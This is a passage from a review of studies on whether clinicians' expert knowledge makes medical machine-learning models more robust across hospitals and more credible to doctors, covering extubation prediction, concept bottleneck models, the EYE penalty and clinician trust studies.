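For EAML, a 2025 study of children on ventilators by Digitale and colleagues comes closest to such a comparison. Doctors have to judge when a child can breathe without the tube. If they remove it too early, they may have to put it back, and if they wait too long, the child risks pneumonia and lung injury. The study used records of 1,436 intubations in two intensive care units. The researchers trained the model on data from a referral hospital's unit, which takes children with complex illnesses, and held back a fifth of that data for an internal test. The external test used data from a community children's hospital that treats many injuries. Every four hours, the model predicted whether the child would be successfully off the ventilator 12 hours later.

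RuleFit selected 46 rules. Twenty-five clinicians, including doctors, nurses and respiratory therapists, each rated them in about 20 minutes. In the second unit, the original model had an AUC of 0.791 and the best version with expert input had 0.799, a difference of 0.007 before rounding (95% confidence interval 0.002 to 0.013). Expert input brought no gain in the first unit (AUC 0.817 without it and 0.814 with it), as in the original EAML study.

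An AUC gain of 0.007 is small. If each moment when a child was 12 hours from coming off the ventilator is paired with a moment when a child was not, the new model ranks about seven more pairs in every 1,000 correctly. The researchers think the difference is unlikely to matter clinically, presumably because the two units' patients were fairly similar.

Removing a single rule raised the AUC by 0.006, which was most of the gain. The rule described children who had typically been on the ventilator for only 12 hours and were less sedated than average. In the training data, none of these children was successfully off the ventilator 12 hours later, yet the clinicians rated their chances well above average. The success rate for such children was 20 per cent in the internal test and 40 per cent in the second unit, so the clinicians were right to distrust the rule. However, their reasoning may have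 been wrong. The researchers suspect that some took the 12 hours to mean that somebody already thought the child was ready to come off the ventilator. A cautious statistician might also have distrusted a success rate of exactly zero without asking a clinician.

Even this small gain is uncertain. Both units belong to the same health system and use the same record software, so the study couldn't test the model on unfamiliar coding habits. The survey went to clinicians in both units, so some of the experts may have known the test unit well. The researchers had no separate validation set for choosing how many rules to remove, so they reported seven versions of the model. All seven scored higher than the original in the second unit, but only three were clearly better.

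The definition of the outcome is also a problem. The researchers counted a prediction period as unsuccessful if nobody had tried to remove the tube, so the model mostly learned to predict when clinicians would try. Clinicians' ratings may have helped partly because clinicians are good at predicting each other, which wouldn't show that they can tell when a child could safely have come off the ventilator sooner.

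### Choosing causes in eight health tasks

The extubation study used experts to weaken a few rules. Nastl and Hardt relied on causal knowledge much more heavily, removing every feature that didn't qualify as a cause. This made their models less accurate in all 16 tasks.

Eight of those tasks concern health: diabetes, high blood pressure, sepsis, lead in children's blood, hospital readmission, death in hospital, length of stay in intensive care, and use of medical services. The result was the same in all eight, within the margins of error, but the gaps were sometimes small. For diabetes, the plotted accuracies on the new population span only about one percentage point, even including a model that predicts the same answer for everybody. For income, they span about 20 points. The result also held for balanced accuracy, which gives equal weight to the groups with and without the outcome.

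The way the researchers sorted the features made it hard for expertise to help. For sepsis, they counted 5 of 40 features as clear causes and 39 as at least arguable ones, so the strict selection discarded 35 features and the loose one discarded only one. A clinician reviewing a model would be more likely to object to a handful of suspicious features. The changes in population also differed from a move to a new hospital. The researchers trained the high blood pressure model on people who weren't overweight and tested it on people who were, and they tested the model of hospital deaths on a new group, patients insured by Medicare, the American programme mainly for older people. Such changes affect who the patients are but don't necessarily affect what a doctor's order or a marker on an X-ray means.

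Machlanski and colleagues object that many of the supposed causes did not have a stable relationship with the outcome. In the income task, for instance, place of birth and race counted as causes, but their relationship with income differed considerably between parts of the United States. This is a good objection to treating the study as a test of causal theory, which guarantees stability only if a model has all the real causes. It is a weaker defence of expert input, because a developer who is thinking of asking experts to choose features needs to know how well people choose, mistakes included. In this study, the selection made the models worse. The objection also rests on three non-medical tasks, so it does not explain the results for the health tasks.

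Nastl and Hardt checked whether mistakes in sorting the features could explain their findings. They added or removed single features and drew 500 random sets of features per task. Only a few random sets clearly beat the full set, all in a task about pupils' answers to online exercises. If a few unstable features seriously hurt performance, one might expect some random sets without them to do better. But the 25 features in the diabetes task can form more than 33 million sets, so 500 draws could easily miss a good one.

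The two researchers don't rule out that causal knowledge can help elsewhere. They point to two promising cases, the asthma pattern in the pneumonia data and a hospital that changed its record software.

### Grouping measurements by what they mean

That hospital, in Boston, is the source of the MIMIC data. The public version of the database hides the year of each admission, but Nestor, McDermott and colleagues got permission to use the years for *Feature Robustness in Non-stationary Health Records* (2019). They could therefore train models on earlier years and test them on later ones, using 21,877 intensive-care stays. When the hospital changed its software in 2008, the measurements got new codes. The code for heart rate, for example, changed from 211 to 220045. After the change, a model trained on the old codes had almost no usable inputs.

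Experts sorted the 181 measurements into 68 groups with the same clinical meaning. One group contained both heart-rate codes, and another contained blood sugar measured from a finger prick, from serum and from whole blood. With the raw codes, the AUC of a random forest for predicting death fell by as much as 0.29 in later years. With the experts' groups, it fell by at most 0.06. For predicting stays of more than three days, the largest fall was 0.10 with the raw codes and 0.03 with the groups.

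The researchers also tried two automatic alternatives. One compressed the measurements into 68 numerical combinations without regard to their meaning, and did worse than the raw codes. The other matched the names of measurements to a standard medical vocabulary. It helped two of the four types of model somewhat, but the other two still performed poorly. Having fewer inputs therefore can't explain the experts' success.

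This is a far larger benefit than in the extubation study, but the experts only had to know that two codes both meant heart rate, which is closer to record-keeping than to medicine. They could also see the new codes when they made the groups, so they were correcting for a change that had already happened. A hospital can do the same whenever it replaces its software. The result is much weaker evidence of whether clinicians can predict which patterns will fail at a hospital they have never seen.

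### How a concept bottleneck works

Images don't come with codes that an expert can group, so a concept bottleneck model converts the image into clinical terms before classifying it.

Suppose the task is to identify a type of white blood cell. People first label the training images with concepts, such as the shape of the nucleus and the colour of the granules (small grains inside the cell). A network then learns to estimate those concepts from an image. For the colour of the cell body, its output might be 10 per cent light blue, 10 per cent purple-blue and 80 per cent blue. A smaller model predicts the cell type from these estimates alone, so a mark in the corner of the picture can affect the answer only by changing one of them. A pathologist can read the estimates and often see where a wrong answer came from.

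The protection is only partial, because an unfamiliar stain can make the network misjudge a colour, and the smaller model can still rely on a concept that just happened to be useful in the training images. In *Integrating Clinical Knowledge into Concept Bottleneck Models*, Pang, Ke and colleagues (2024) tried to fix the second problem. A pathologist looked at 50 images and rated the importance of 11 concepts for each of five cell types as high, middle or low. Granule colour, for example, matters a great deal for recognising eosinophils, whose granules are red.

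During training, the computer sets the estimates for one concept to zero and measures how much the predicted probability of a cell type changes:

ΔY = |p(with all concepts) − p(without this concept)|.

The computer adds a penalty of 1 − ΔY for a concept the pathologist ranked high, ΔY for one she ranked low, and nothing for one in the middle. In an invented example, the model gives a cell a 0.90 probability of being an eosinophil. The probability falls to 0.30 without granule colour, which she ranked high, and to 0.70 without cell shape, which she ranked low. ΔY is 0.60 for granule colour and 0.20 for cell shape, so the penalties are 0.40 and 0.20. To reduce them, the model has to depend more on granule colour and less on cell shape. As in EAML, a number λ sets the weight of these penalties relative to fitting the training data.

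### Blood cells and skin

Without the pathologist's ranking, the blood-cell model had an F1 score above 99 out of 100 on images from the collection it was trained on. On two outside collections, with different stains and imaging devices, it scored 66.3 and 54.5. The ranking raised these scores to 70.5 and 58.4. When Pang and colleagues replaced the ranking with random guidance, the scores were 67.4 and 52.7. The pathologist's knowledge therefore seems to have helped beyond any effect of the extra penalty, although the margins of error overlap. Her ranking recovered only about a tenth of the drop in score between the original collection and the outside ones.

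The same researchers trained a model on 910 photographs to separate benign from malignant skin conditions, and tested it on an outside collection of 656. This time they took the clinical knowledge from a discussion in *SkinCon* (2023), which describes the labelled images. *SkinCon* reports that a model trained on those images associated ulcers and black colouring with cancer, as a dermatologist would, but also associated scars with benign growths. Some guidance might be useful here, because skin cancers can come back beside the scar from an earlier removal.

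Guidance improved the F1 score on the outside collection in all six versions of the skin model, by between 1.3 and 4.4 points. In the version that gained most, guidance raised the score from 51.6 to 56.0, but replacing the final classifier with the simplest one raised it more, to 58.9, without using any clinical knowledge.

One conference reviewer recommended rejecting the paper, partly because it compared the guided model only with a basic concept bottleneck and not with newer types. Pang and colleagues replied that the conference's rules didn't let them add experiments at that stage. They expect their method to help newer models too. It may, but a better model might leave less for the pathologist to correct.

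### Knowledge from medical texts

Developers may not need a clinician to supply the concepts. KnoBo, the system in *A Textbook Remedy for Domain Shifts* (Yang, Gandhi and colleagues, 2024), gets them from PubMed, a database of medical papers. A language model turns retrieved passages into 150 questions about an image, such as whether a chest X-ray shows hazy patches in the lungs. Small classifiers learn to answer the questions, and a final layer adds up the weighted answers. The language model also marks whether each answer should count for or against a diagnosis, and training penalises weights with the opposite sign.

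The researchers built ten deliberately harsh tests. In each one, a shortcut predicts the correct diagnosis in the training images but the wrong one in the test images. For example, all the X-rays with a disease might come from one hospital and all those without it from another, with the hospitals swapped for the test. In the test that swapped two X-ray collections, an ordinary network's accuracy fell from 99.9 to 0.1 per cent, while KnoBo's fell from 91.6 to 52.3. The researchers also used ten ordinary datasets, which they split at random.

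| Average accuracy | Ordinary network | KnoBo |
|---|---|---|
| X-rays, shortcut still works | 96.7% | 89.7% |
| X-rays, shortcut reversed | 17.0% | 58.8% |
| X-rays, ordinary datasets | 70.2% | 73.1% |
| Skin, shortcut still works | 95.6% | 86.0% |
| Skin, shortcut reversed | 47.6% | 70.5% |
| Skin, ordinary datasets | 84.3% | 78.1% |

KnoBo's gains after a reversal are very large, and they come mainly from avoiding confident errors. Its score of 58.8 per cent on X-rays is still poor, since guessing would score 50 per cent on these tests. On the ordinary skin datasets, it was about six points less accurate than the network.

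Whether that trade is worthwhile depends on how likely a reversal is. Suppose KnoBo costs a points of accuracy while the shortcut works and gains b points when it reverses. If the probability of a reversal is p, KnoBo is the better choice when

p > a / (a + b).

The threshold is about 14 per cent for X-rays (a = 7.0, b = 41.8) and about 30 per cent for skin (a = 9.6, b = 22.9). In practice, a complete reversal is probably much rarer than either threshold. Shortcuts are more likely to weaken than to reverse, and the gain would then be smaller.

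It's also unclear how much the medical literature contributed. When the language model wrote the questions without any documents, the average score over all tests fell by less than a point for both X-rays and skin images. A network trained on the same concept labels but without the bottleneck scored 55.1 per cent on the reversed X-rays, close to KnoBo's 58.8, but only 59.1 per cent on the reversed skin images, well below KnoBo's 70.5. So for X-rays, most of the benefit came from teaching the network medical concepts rather than from the bottleneck.

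KnoBo is therefore evidence for building medical knowledge into a model, but not necessarily for involving clinicians. Only two people with medical training judged the questions, both of them students, and they rated a sample afterwards. They found nearly all the sampled questions relevant to diagnosis, but were less sure that the questions were answerable from an image.

### A second hospital and a later decade

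*Experience with Single Domain Generalization in Real World Medical Imaging Deployments* (Banerjee, Srivathsan and Gupta, 2026) reports two further tests. One concerns brain scans that surgeons use to find where a patient's seizures start. Software splits each scan into 100 to 200 component images, most of which show noise or normal brain activity. A neural network learned to recognise the noise. A separate classifier used experts' knowledge of where seizure activity appears relative to the brain's anatomy, and could override the network if it was more than 90 per cent confident.

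The researchers trained the system on 52 children in Phoenix and tested it on 31 patients in North Carolina, where the scanner was a different make and some patients were adults. The best network without expert knowledge had an accuracy of 64.5 per cent (20 patients), expert knowledge alone 83.8 per cent (26), and the combination 90.3 per cent (28). The combination was therefore right about two more patients than expert knowledge alone. When the researchers trained in North Carolina and tested in Phoenix, the figures were 61.5, 50.0 and 75.0 per cent. It is encouraging that the combination was the most accurate in both directions. But expert knowledge alone didn't transfer reliably, perhaps because a classifier still had to learn how to apply it from patients at the training site.

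The other test was to detect narrowed heart arteries from heart tracings recorded during exercise at the Mayo Clinic. An ordinary network trained on patients from 2010 did badly on 92 patients from 2025. Its predictions of disease were right 79 per cent of the time in 2010 and 46 per cent in 2025, while its predictions of no disease went from 82 per cent right to 49 per cent. A change in how common the disease was should, alone, have raised one of these figures and lowered the other, so the network had got worse at telling patients with the disease from those without it.

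Banerjee and colleagues blame a change in which patients had the confirming test, an X-ray of the arteries. Before 2012, doctors ordered it only if the tracing showed one well-known sign of disease. Later they also ordered it for patients without that sign, so the 2025 group included people with subtler disease that was rare in the network's training data.

With expert guidance, the researchers used only five of the tracing's 12 leads (the recordings from different angles) and only the period of greatest exertion. In 2025, this system's predictions of disease were right 75 per cent of the time, and its predictions of no disease 76 per cent. The experts' selections account for about four points of the nearly 30-point gain over the ordinary network, since a version of the same system with all 12 leads and every level of exertion reached 71.5 and 72.0 per cent. The rest of the gain came from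 other differences between the system and the ordinary network, some of which may also reflect expert knowledge.

### Adapting to new devices without expert rules

Another alternative to expert input is to adapt a model to new equipment automatically. Tu, Reddy and colleagues (2026), in *International Multi-Centre Validation of Unsupervised Domain Adaptation*, tested one such method on scans of the fovea, the central part of the retina, to detect children and adults whose foveas had stopped developing early. A network trained on one make of scanner and applied to another classified 95 per cent of the normal foveas as abnormal. Its F1 score was still 0.86, because most of the foveas really were abnormal.

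The researchers then trained a network with three connected parts. One part turns a scan into a list of numerical features, another uses them to classify the fovea, and the third uses them to guess which device took the scan. Training minimises

L = L_c − λL_d,

where L_c is the error in classifying the fovea and L_d is the error in guessing the device. Because of the minus sign, the features improve when they make the device harder to guess. At the same time, the guessing part keeps trying to improve, so the network can succeed only by removing traces of the device. The method needs diagnoses for scans from the original device, but only unlabelled scans from the new one.

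This reduced the false-positive rate from 95 to 11 per cent and raised the F1 score to 0.97. The researchers also excluded from training 242 scans from a fourth manufacturer, taken at centres in Britain, the United States and South Korea. Four of their six models had AUCs between 0.954 and 0.976 on these scans, and the other two had AUCs of 0.871 and 0.793.

No clinician wrote or rated a rule for any of this. The results are at least as strong as those of the studies with expert guidance, although the tasks are too different for a direct comparison. Experts still supplied the diagnoses, and the researchers used their knowledge of the eye when they added scans from beside the fovea, which can resemble arrested development.

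The method also has a weakness that clinical knowledge could help with. In the pneumonia study that pooled two hospitals, the disease was far more common at one of them. A real sign of pneumonia would therefore have helped identify the hospital, so this kind of training would have discouraged the network from using it. The retinal study mostly avoided this problem because abnormal foveas were similarly common across its training datasets, affecting between 59 and 71 per cent of people in each. The method also could not have corrected the asthma rule, since that pattern may hold at every hospital.

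### What a fair test needs

A fair test needs patients from an independent site, a separate validation set for choosing settings, and a control in which the expert input is random or scrambled. The table leaves out the validation set because no study of expert input used one outside site to choose settings and another to test them.

| Study | Expert input | New patients | Result without and with it | Independent site? | Random control? |
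|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digitale and colleagues | Ratings of 46 rules | Second children's unit | AUC 0.791 and 0.799 | Partly: same health system | No |
| Nastl and Hardt, health tasks | Choice of causal features | Other patient groups | Worse with it in all eight, within error margins | Mostly different groups, not hospitals | Partly: random feature sets |
| Nestor and colleagues | Grouping of 181 measurements | Later years | Largest AUC fall 0.29 and 0.06 | No: one hospital | Partly: automatic groupings |
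| Pang and colleagues, blood cells | One pathologist's ranking | Two outside collections | F1 66.3 and 70.5; 54.5 and 58.4 | Yes | Yes |
| Pang and colleagues, skin | Ranking from a published discussion | One outside collection | F1 higher by 1.3 to 4.4 points | Yes | No |
| Yang and colleagues, X-rays | Concepts from medical texts | Reversed shortcuts | Accuracy 17.0% and 58.8% | In one test of five | Partly: concepts written without documents |
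| Yang and colleagues, skin | Concepts from medical texts | Reversed shortcuts | Accuracy 47.6% and 70.5% | In one test of five | Partly: concepts written without documents |
| Banerjee and colleagues, brain scans | Knowledge of brain anatomy | Second hospital, in both directions | Average F1 77.2 and 90.2 | Yes | No |
| Banerjee and colleagues, heart tracings | Choice of leads and exertion | 92 patients, 15 years later | Correct when predicting disease: 46% and 75% | No: same health system | No |
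| Tu and colleagues | No expert rules | Fourth device, three centres | AUC 0.793 to 0.976 across six models | Mostly | Not applicable |

The experts should be independent, as well as the patients. If the people rating the rules work at the test hospital, they can bring in knowledge of its habits that developers wouldn't have when they send the model somewhere new. The test should also include enough patients that two or three can't decide the result.

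The validation set matters because a good result at one new site doesn't guarantee a good result at the next. The retinal study came closest to having one, since its models adapted to one device before being tested on another. A developer who had stopped after the first outside test would have chosen the model with the highest accuracy on the device it had adapted to, 97 per cent, but that model was the worst of the six on the fourth manufacturer's scans.

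Testing only how well a model ranks patients can also miss errors in the risks it predicts. Ploddi and colleagues describe a project that combined models from several health databases and tested the combined model on another. Its ranking of patients improved, but its predicted risks were still poorly calibrated, meaning they didn't match how often the outcome occurred. If a model gives every patient twice the true risk, the ranking and therefore the AUC stay the same, but a doctor who treats everyone with a predicted risk above 10 per cent will treat too many people.

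A scrambled control would be easy to run for EAML. Researchers could shuffle the clinicians' ratings among the 46 extubation rules, rebuild the model, and repeat this a thousand times to see how often meaningless ratings raise the AUC by 0.007. This could happen surprisingly often. The rule ranked lowest in the data would be 22.5 places from its shuffled expert rank on average, compared with 11.5 for a rule in the middle. Removing the rules with the largest gaps would therefore tend to remove those with the most extreme success rates, some of which are extreme only by chance. The rule responsible for most of the gain in the extubation study had the lowest success rate of all 46.

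## Whether expert involvement makes a model credible to clinicians

Clinicians' input has had mixed effects on accuracy, but many people who favour it also expect doctors to use a model more readily if its reasons make medical sense. This will happen only if expert input brings the model's reasons closer to medical knowledge and clinicians care enough about those reasons to change what they do. Researchers can check the reasons by computer, which is much easier than finding out how clinicians react.

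### What counts as credible

*Learning Credible Models* (Wang, Oh and colleagues, 2018) proposed a formal definition of credibility for linear models, which multiply each feature by a weight and add up the results. Features are often correlated, so a model could give the weight to one or another. Suppose a hospital gives an antibiotic to nearly everyone on one ward and hardly anyone elsewhere, and the antibiotic raises the risk of a bowel infection. A model can predict the infection about equally well from the antibiotic or from the ward. A doctor would find the antibiotic a much better reason, and the ward would stop being a useful predictor if the hospital changed its prescribing.

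Under the definition, experts first list the features that they know or believe to be important. A linear model is then credible if it meets two conditions:

- Within a group of correlated features that help to predict the outcome, the listed features share the weight, and as few of the unlisted ones as possible have any.
- The model performs about as well as models built with other standard penalties.

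A credible model can drop a listed feature that doesn't help prediction, so experts settle only the choices that the data leave open. EAML gives clinicians more power, because it weakens a rule they doubt even when the rule fits the data well.

### The EYE penalty

Wang and colleagues' method is called expert yielded estimates (EYE). Like LASSO, it adds a penalty on the weights to the usual measure of error. The computer chooses the list of weights θ that minimises

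L(θ, X, y) + nλ · eye(θ), where

eye(θ) = ‖(1 − r) ⊙ θ‖₁ + √(‖(1 − r) ⊙ θ‖₁² + ‖r ⊙ θ‖₂²).

X contains the patients' features, y is what happened to them, and L measures how badly the model fits. The number of observations is n, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. The experts' list, r, has a 1 for each known risk factor and a 0 for every other feature. The symbol ⊙ multiplies two lists entry by entry, so r ⊙ θ keeps only the weights of the known factors and (1 − r) ⊙ θ keeps only the others. ‖·‖₁ is the sum of the weights' absolute values, and ‖·‖₂ is the square root of the sum of their squares.

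The penalty is u + √(u² + k²), where u is the sum of the absolute values of the weights on unlisted features and k is the square root of the sum of the squared weights on known factors. Because u appears twice, the formula penalizes weight on unlisted features more than weight on known factors.

Suppose two features match each other in every patient, as the antibiotic and the ward might in an extreme case, and their weights must sum to 1. Only one of the features is a known risk factor.

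| Weight on the known factor | Weight on the other feature | EYE penalty | LASSO penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 + √(0 + 1) = 1 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 + √(0.25 + 0.25) ≈ 1.21 | 1 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 + √(1 + 0) = 2 | 1 |

All three models make the same predictions, so only the penalty can distinguish them. LASSO's penalty is 1 for each, so its choice among them is arbitrary. EYE's penalty is lowest when all the weight is on the known factor. If both features were known factors, EYE's penalty would be about 0.71 for an even split and 1 for putting all the weight on one of them. EYE would therefore choose the even split, and a doctor would see both risk factors in the model, whereas LASSO might keep only one.

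A more obvious penalty would square the weights of known factors and add the sizes of the others, for example 0.5k² + u. This works when the two weights sum to 1, since the penalty is 0.5 with all the weight on the known factor and 1 with all of it on the other feature. But if the weights have to sum to 4, the penalty is smallest with 1 on the known factor and 3 on the other feature (3.5, against 8 with everything on the known factor). Wang and colleagues rejected this penalty because the favoured feature depended on the settings. With EYE, making all the weights four times larger makes the penalty four times larger, so favouring the known factor always gives the smaller penalty.

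EYE does not account for whether a feature raises or lowers the risk. The experts list only which features matter, and the penalty ignores the signs of the weights. In the pneumonia example, doctors would surely list asthma as a risk factor. EYE would then make it easier for the model to keep asthma, even with a weight that lowered the predicted risk for asthmatics, and the model would still count as credible under the definition. Developers would have to check the signs separately or add a monotonic constraint.

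### Hospital infections and intensive care

Wang and colleagues tested EYE on *Clostridium difficile*, a serious bowel infection that patients can catch in hospital. They used 143,602 adult stays at a large American hospital, about 1 per cent of which led to an infection. The records gave 4,739 yes-or-no features. The researchers worked with infectious disease experts to mark 264 of them as known risk factors. They trained the models on five years of data and tested them on the following year.

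They ranked the features by the size of their weights and measured agreement with the experts using average precision, which is 1 if all the known factors come first. A random order would score about 0.06 here. They repeated the test on a public dataset of 4,000 intensive-care patients, where the task was to predict death in hospital from the first two days of measurements. Out of 130 features, the expert list for that task consisted of age and 15 measurements from an established severity score.

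| Method | Infection: agreement | Infection: AUC | Intensive care: agreement | Intensive care: AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EYE | 0.204 | 0.753 | 0.671 | 0.815 |
| LASSO | 0.032 | 0.760 | 0.131 | 0.823 |
| EYE with a scrambled expert list | 0.031 | 0.748 | 0.589 | 0.792 |
| Expert features alone | 1 (automatic) | 0.598 | 1 (automatic) | 0.754 |

In the infection task, EYE's agreement score was about six times LASSO's. EYE also gave more than negligible weight to far fewer features, about 2 per cent (roughly 95) compared with LASSO's 14 per cent (roughly 680). A doctor is unlikely to read 680 weights, so having fewer may matter as much to them as the agreement does.

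EYE did not make the model more accurate. Its AUC was slightly below LASSO's in both tasks, and in the infection task it was 0.015 below that of the best method. Wang and colleagues had hoped that known risk factors might stay predictive longer than other correlations, but EYE showed no advantage on data from the later year. One year at one hospital is a weak test of that idea. The model limited to the experts' features did far worse in the infection task. The definition therefore needs its condition about performance, since a model can agree with experts perfectly and be nearly useless.

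As a control, the researchers scrambled the list by shuffling the experts' marks among the features at random. The agreement scores for this control appear to measure agreement with the scrambled list. In the infection task, the scrambled list had little influence on the model, which Wang and colleagues took as a sign that EYE can recover when experts are wrong. In intensive care, however, the model ranked the randomly chosen features almost as highly as the real risk factors. The researchers suspect that the intensive care measurements are so closely correlated that many different sets of them predict death about equally well.

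If developers can make a model match experts' beliefs with little loss of accuracy, agreement in the intensive-care task is weak evidence that the experts were right. Developers could then give two groups of doctors with different beliefs about why patients die separate models, each seeming to confirm that group's view. Doctors would need to know how much the experts' list had shaped the model before treating the agreement as evidence.

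Wang and colleagues didn't show any of the models to clinicians to see which they would trust or use. Gennatas and colleagues likewise suggested that EAML could raise clinicians' trust but didn't test whether it does.

### What clinicians use and say they would use

The most direct test would give clinicians two versions of the same model, one built with expert input and one without, and record which they used. Such trials are very hard to find. The closest may be *Acceptance of rules generated by machine learning among medical experts* (Pazzani, Mani and Shankle, 2001), which Wang and colleagues cite. A computer learned rules with and without monotonic constraints, and experts were on average more willing to use the constrained ones. This supports the link between credibility and acceptance, but the experts only said how willing they were to use a few simple rules and never used them on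 patients.

Most other evidence concerns a single tool, without a comparison. The best sign that clinicians accept a tool is that they use it in their work. Khan, Bolas and Mahmud (2025), in *Five essential features for adoption of clinical risk prediction tools*, studied the VOCAL-Penn score, which estimates the risks of surgery for people with cirrhosis (scarring of the liver). More than 15,000 people use it each year, and major medical societies include it in their guidelines.

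The researchers interviewed 22 clinicians, nine of whom used the score regularly. Many of their concerns were practical. They wanted a result in under a minute, on a phone if necessary, from facts they already had. They also wanted evidence that the score worked at other hospitals. Whether it made medical sense mattered to them too. One clinician trusted the score partly because it included the variables they considered relevant. Another disliked one of its inputs, a general rating of the patient's fitness for surgery, because different doctors would rate the same patient differently.

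Credibility therefore seems to help, but a credible model that takes ten minutes to fill in could easily go unused. The interviews can't show how much each reason contributed. The interviewers worked at the university the score is named after, which may have made interviewees politer about the score.

In *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2016) asked people to make forecasts and rewarded them for accuracy. Participants could use their own forecasts or those of an imperfect algorithm. They were considerably more likely to choose the algorithm if they could modify its forecasts, even when the researchers severely restricted the changes. They also performed better as a result.

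Letting people slightly adjust an algorithm's forecasts can improve accuracy if it persuades them to use the algorithm. Suppose the algorithm is wrong by 10 points on average and a person by 15. If the person can change each forecast by at most 2 points, the average error can't exceed 12, even if every change makes the forecast worse. But if the algorithm were wrong by 20 points, the same freedom would persuade people to use an algorithm less accurate than they are, because their acceptance would depend on having some control, whatever the algorithm's quality.

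When clinicians like a model they helped to build, it may therefore be because the model is better or because they had a say in it. The experiment can't show which, because the participants changed the algorithm's output, not the algorithm itself, and they weren't treating patients. Reactions also vary between audiences. *Algorithm appreciation* (Logg, Minson and Moore, 2019) found that lay people often preferred advice from an algorithm to advice from a person, while experienced professionals relied on algorithms less.

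### A system for stroke patients

Clinicians' statements about what they are willing to do are weaker evidence than their choices when a reward depends on them. *Enhancing Clinician Decision-Making via Uncertainty-Aware Multi-Expert Fusion for Stroke Rehabilitation* (Ahmed and Rikakis, 2026) describes a system that gives a score from 0 to 3 to each video of a stroke patient doing an arm exercise. The system also reports how certain the score is and which part of the movement went wrong. Physical therapists helped design how the researchers recorded and labelled the movements.

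Four clinicians who had played no part in development each reviewed 100 of the system's assessments after an hour's introduction. All four said that the system fitted clinical practice well and that they would be willing to adopt it. They agreed with every score of 0 or 1 and with nearly every score of 2. For scores of 3, which mean normal movement, they agreed only 67 per cent of the time on average. One clinician agreed with fewer than half of the 3s, which shows that clinicians can be willing to adopt a system even when they disagree with much of its output. That willingness may be reasonable here, since people also find it hard to distinguish normal from nearly normal movement.

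Expert involvement did improve this system's accuracy. The same model was 87.4 per cent accurate when trained on the labels that therapists had helped design, compared with 78.6 per cent when trained on ordinary labels from a single clinician. Ahmed and Rikakis had two versions that differed mainly in how much expertise went into them, but they didn't ask the four clinicians to compare the two, so we don't know whether the clinicians would have been less willing to adopt the less accurate one.

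Clinicians can also reject advice that agrees with established knowledge. In *Enhancing predictive modeling for respiratory support with LLM-driven guideline adherence*, three critical care physicians reviewed 20 cases in which a language model recommended a form of breathing support. Nineteen of the recommendations followed the official guidelines, but the physicians agreed with only 13. They found wrong statements in three of the explanations and important omissions in six cases. Guidelines cover typical patients, so following them isn't enough if the model has missed something about the individual patient.

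### Clinicians' reasons for trusting a model

Interviews involve even fewer people, but they can show why clinicians trust a model. Kelly, Bhardwaj and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating How Clinicians Form Trust in an AI-Based Mental Health Model*, interviewed five of the nine psychologists who screen patients for an online clinic in Denmark. The psychologists tried a model that uses questionnaires to suggest treatment for depression, panic disorder, social phobia or a specific phobia. Its developers had structured it to combine the answers to each questionnaire into a score, as psychologists do. It showed which scores counted for and against each treatment.

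The psychologists liked this, and one said the model thought the way a screener does. One of the four invented patients had reported a phobia but had low scores on every questionnaire, and several psychologists noticed the phobia only after the model's explanation pointed to that answer.

The clinicians would let the model send clear cases on to an interview, but not make a diagnosis or turn anyone away. They also worried that it couldn't read what patients wrote in their own words, which might show signs of suicide risk.

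One psychologist said, "I trust it more because I agree with it", then added that both psychologist and model might be wrong. This could happen because the model had learned from the treatments the clinic's own psychologists had chosen for past patients. A psychologist who agreed with the model was partly agreeing with colleagues, so a mistake the whole team shared would look sensible to all of them. The psychologists had no figures on how often the model was right, although they said they would want such evidence before using it.

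Clinicians can also misunderstand a tool that they helped design. Shulha, Hovdebo and colleagues (2024), in *Integrating Explainable Machine Learning in Clinical Decision Support Systems*, worked with seven physicians in Montreal on a tool for COVID-19. The physicians favoured a tool that would estimate the risk of intensive care from a chest X-ray. The researchers used an existing neural network, so the physicians influenced the choice of tool and its display, but not the model.

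Five of the physicians later tested the finished prototype and praised its design. But despite explicit notes in the tool that the risk score came only from the X-ray, physicians wrongly assumed that it also used the vital signs and laboratory results on the screen. During the design, physicians had asked for more laboratory results and for the patient's details to come before the X-ray, because that is how they normally assess a patient. The familiar layout may have encouraged the mistake. A doctor who believed that the score already included a low oxygen level might fail to allow for it.

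An early version of the prototype's explanations highlighted areas of the lungs that didn't look diseased, so the researchers adjusted the method until the highlighted areas made more sense. They acknowledge that they don't know how well an intuitive map reflects the way the network reached its score. Developers who keep adjusting an explanation until doctors like it may end up with one that is credible but doesn't match how the model works.

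All five testers had taken part in the original discussions, so they were judging a tool they had helped to choose. Shulha and colleagues also cite a review of explainable AI in medical imaging that found no evidence of clinicians helping to design the explanations. Having so few projects to study helps explain why good comparisons are scarce.

### Explanations and wrong advice

Clinicians often ask for explanations because they expect to need them when they disagree with the AI, according to the interview studies reviewed in *Stakeholder perspectives towards diagnostic artificial intelligence*. In *Healthcare Professionals’ Perceptions of AI-Assisted Clinical Decision-Making in Jordan*, 17 of 22 professionals worried about AI giving wrong answers with great confidence. An explanation would be valuable if it exposed such mistakes.

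Jabbour and colleagues tested this in 2023, before their experiment on deferral. They asked 457 hospital clinicians in 13 American states to assess written cases of acute respiratory failure, with chest X-rays. Each clinician saw some predictions from a reasonably accurate model and some from models the researchers had deliberately biased. University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* describes one biased model that rated pneumonia as likely whenever the patient was 80 or older. Half of the clinicians also saw a heat map showing which parts of the X-ray each prediction was based on. A biased model's map could highlight something irrelevant, such as an old patient's low bone density.

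| What clinicians saw | Change in diagnostic accuracy from 73.0% without AI |
|---|---|
| Standard model | +2.9 points |
| Standard model with heat map | +4.4 points |
| Biased model | −11.3 points |
| Biased model with heat map | −9.1 points |

The heat maps recovered about two of the 11 points lost to the biased model, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The maps showed the clue to the bias, but the clinicians mostly didn't use it, perhaps because they didn't know how to read the maps. They also saw one patient at a time, which makes a pattern across patients hard to spot. Bright areas over an old patient's bones look odd, but a clinician can't tell from them that the model gives the same answer for everyone over 80. A clinician who reviews a model's rules during development can see such a pattern stated directly, as doctors did with asthma. So the failure of heat maps at the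 point of use is no reason to think expert review during development would fail too.

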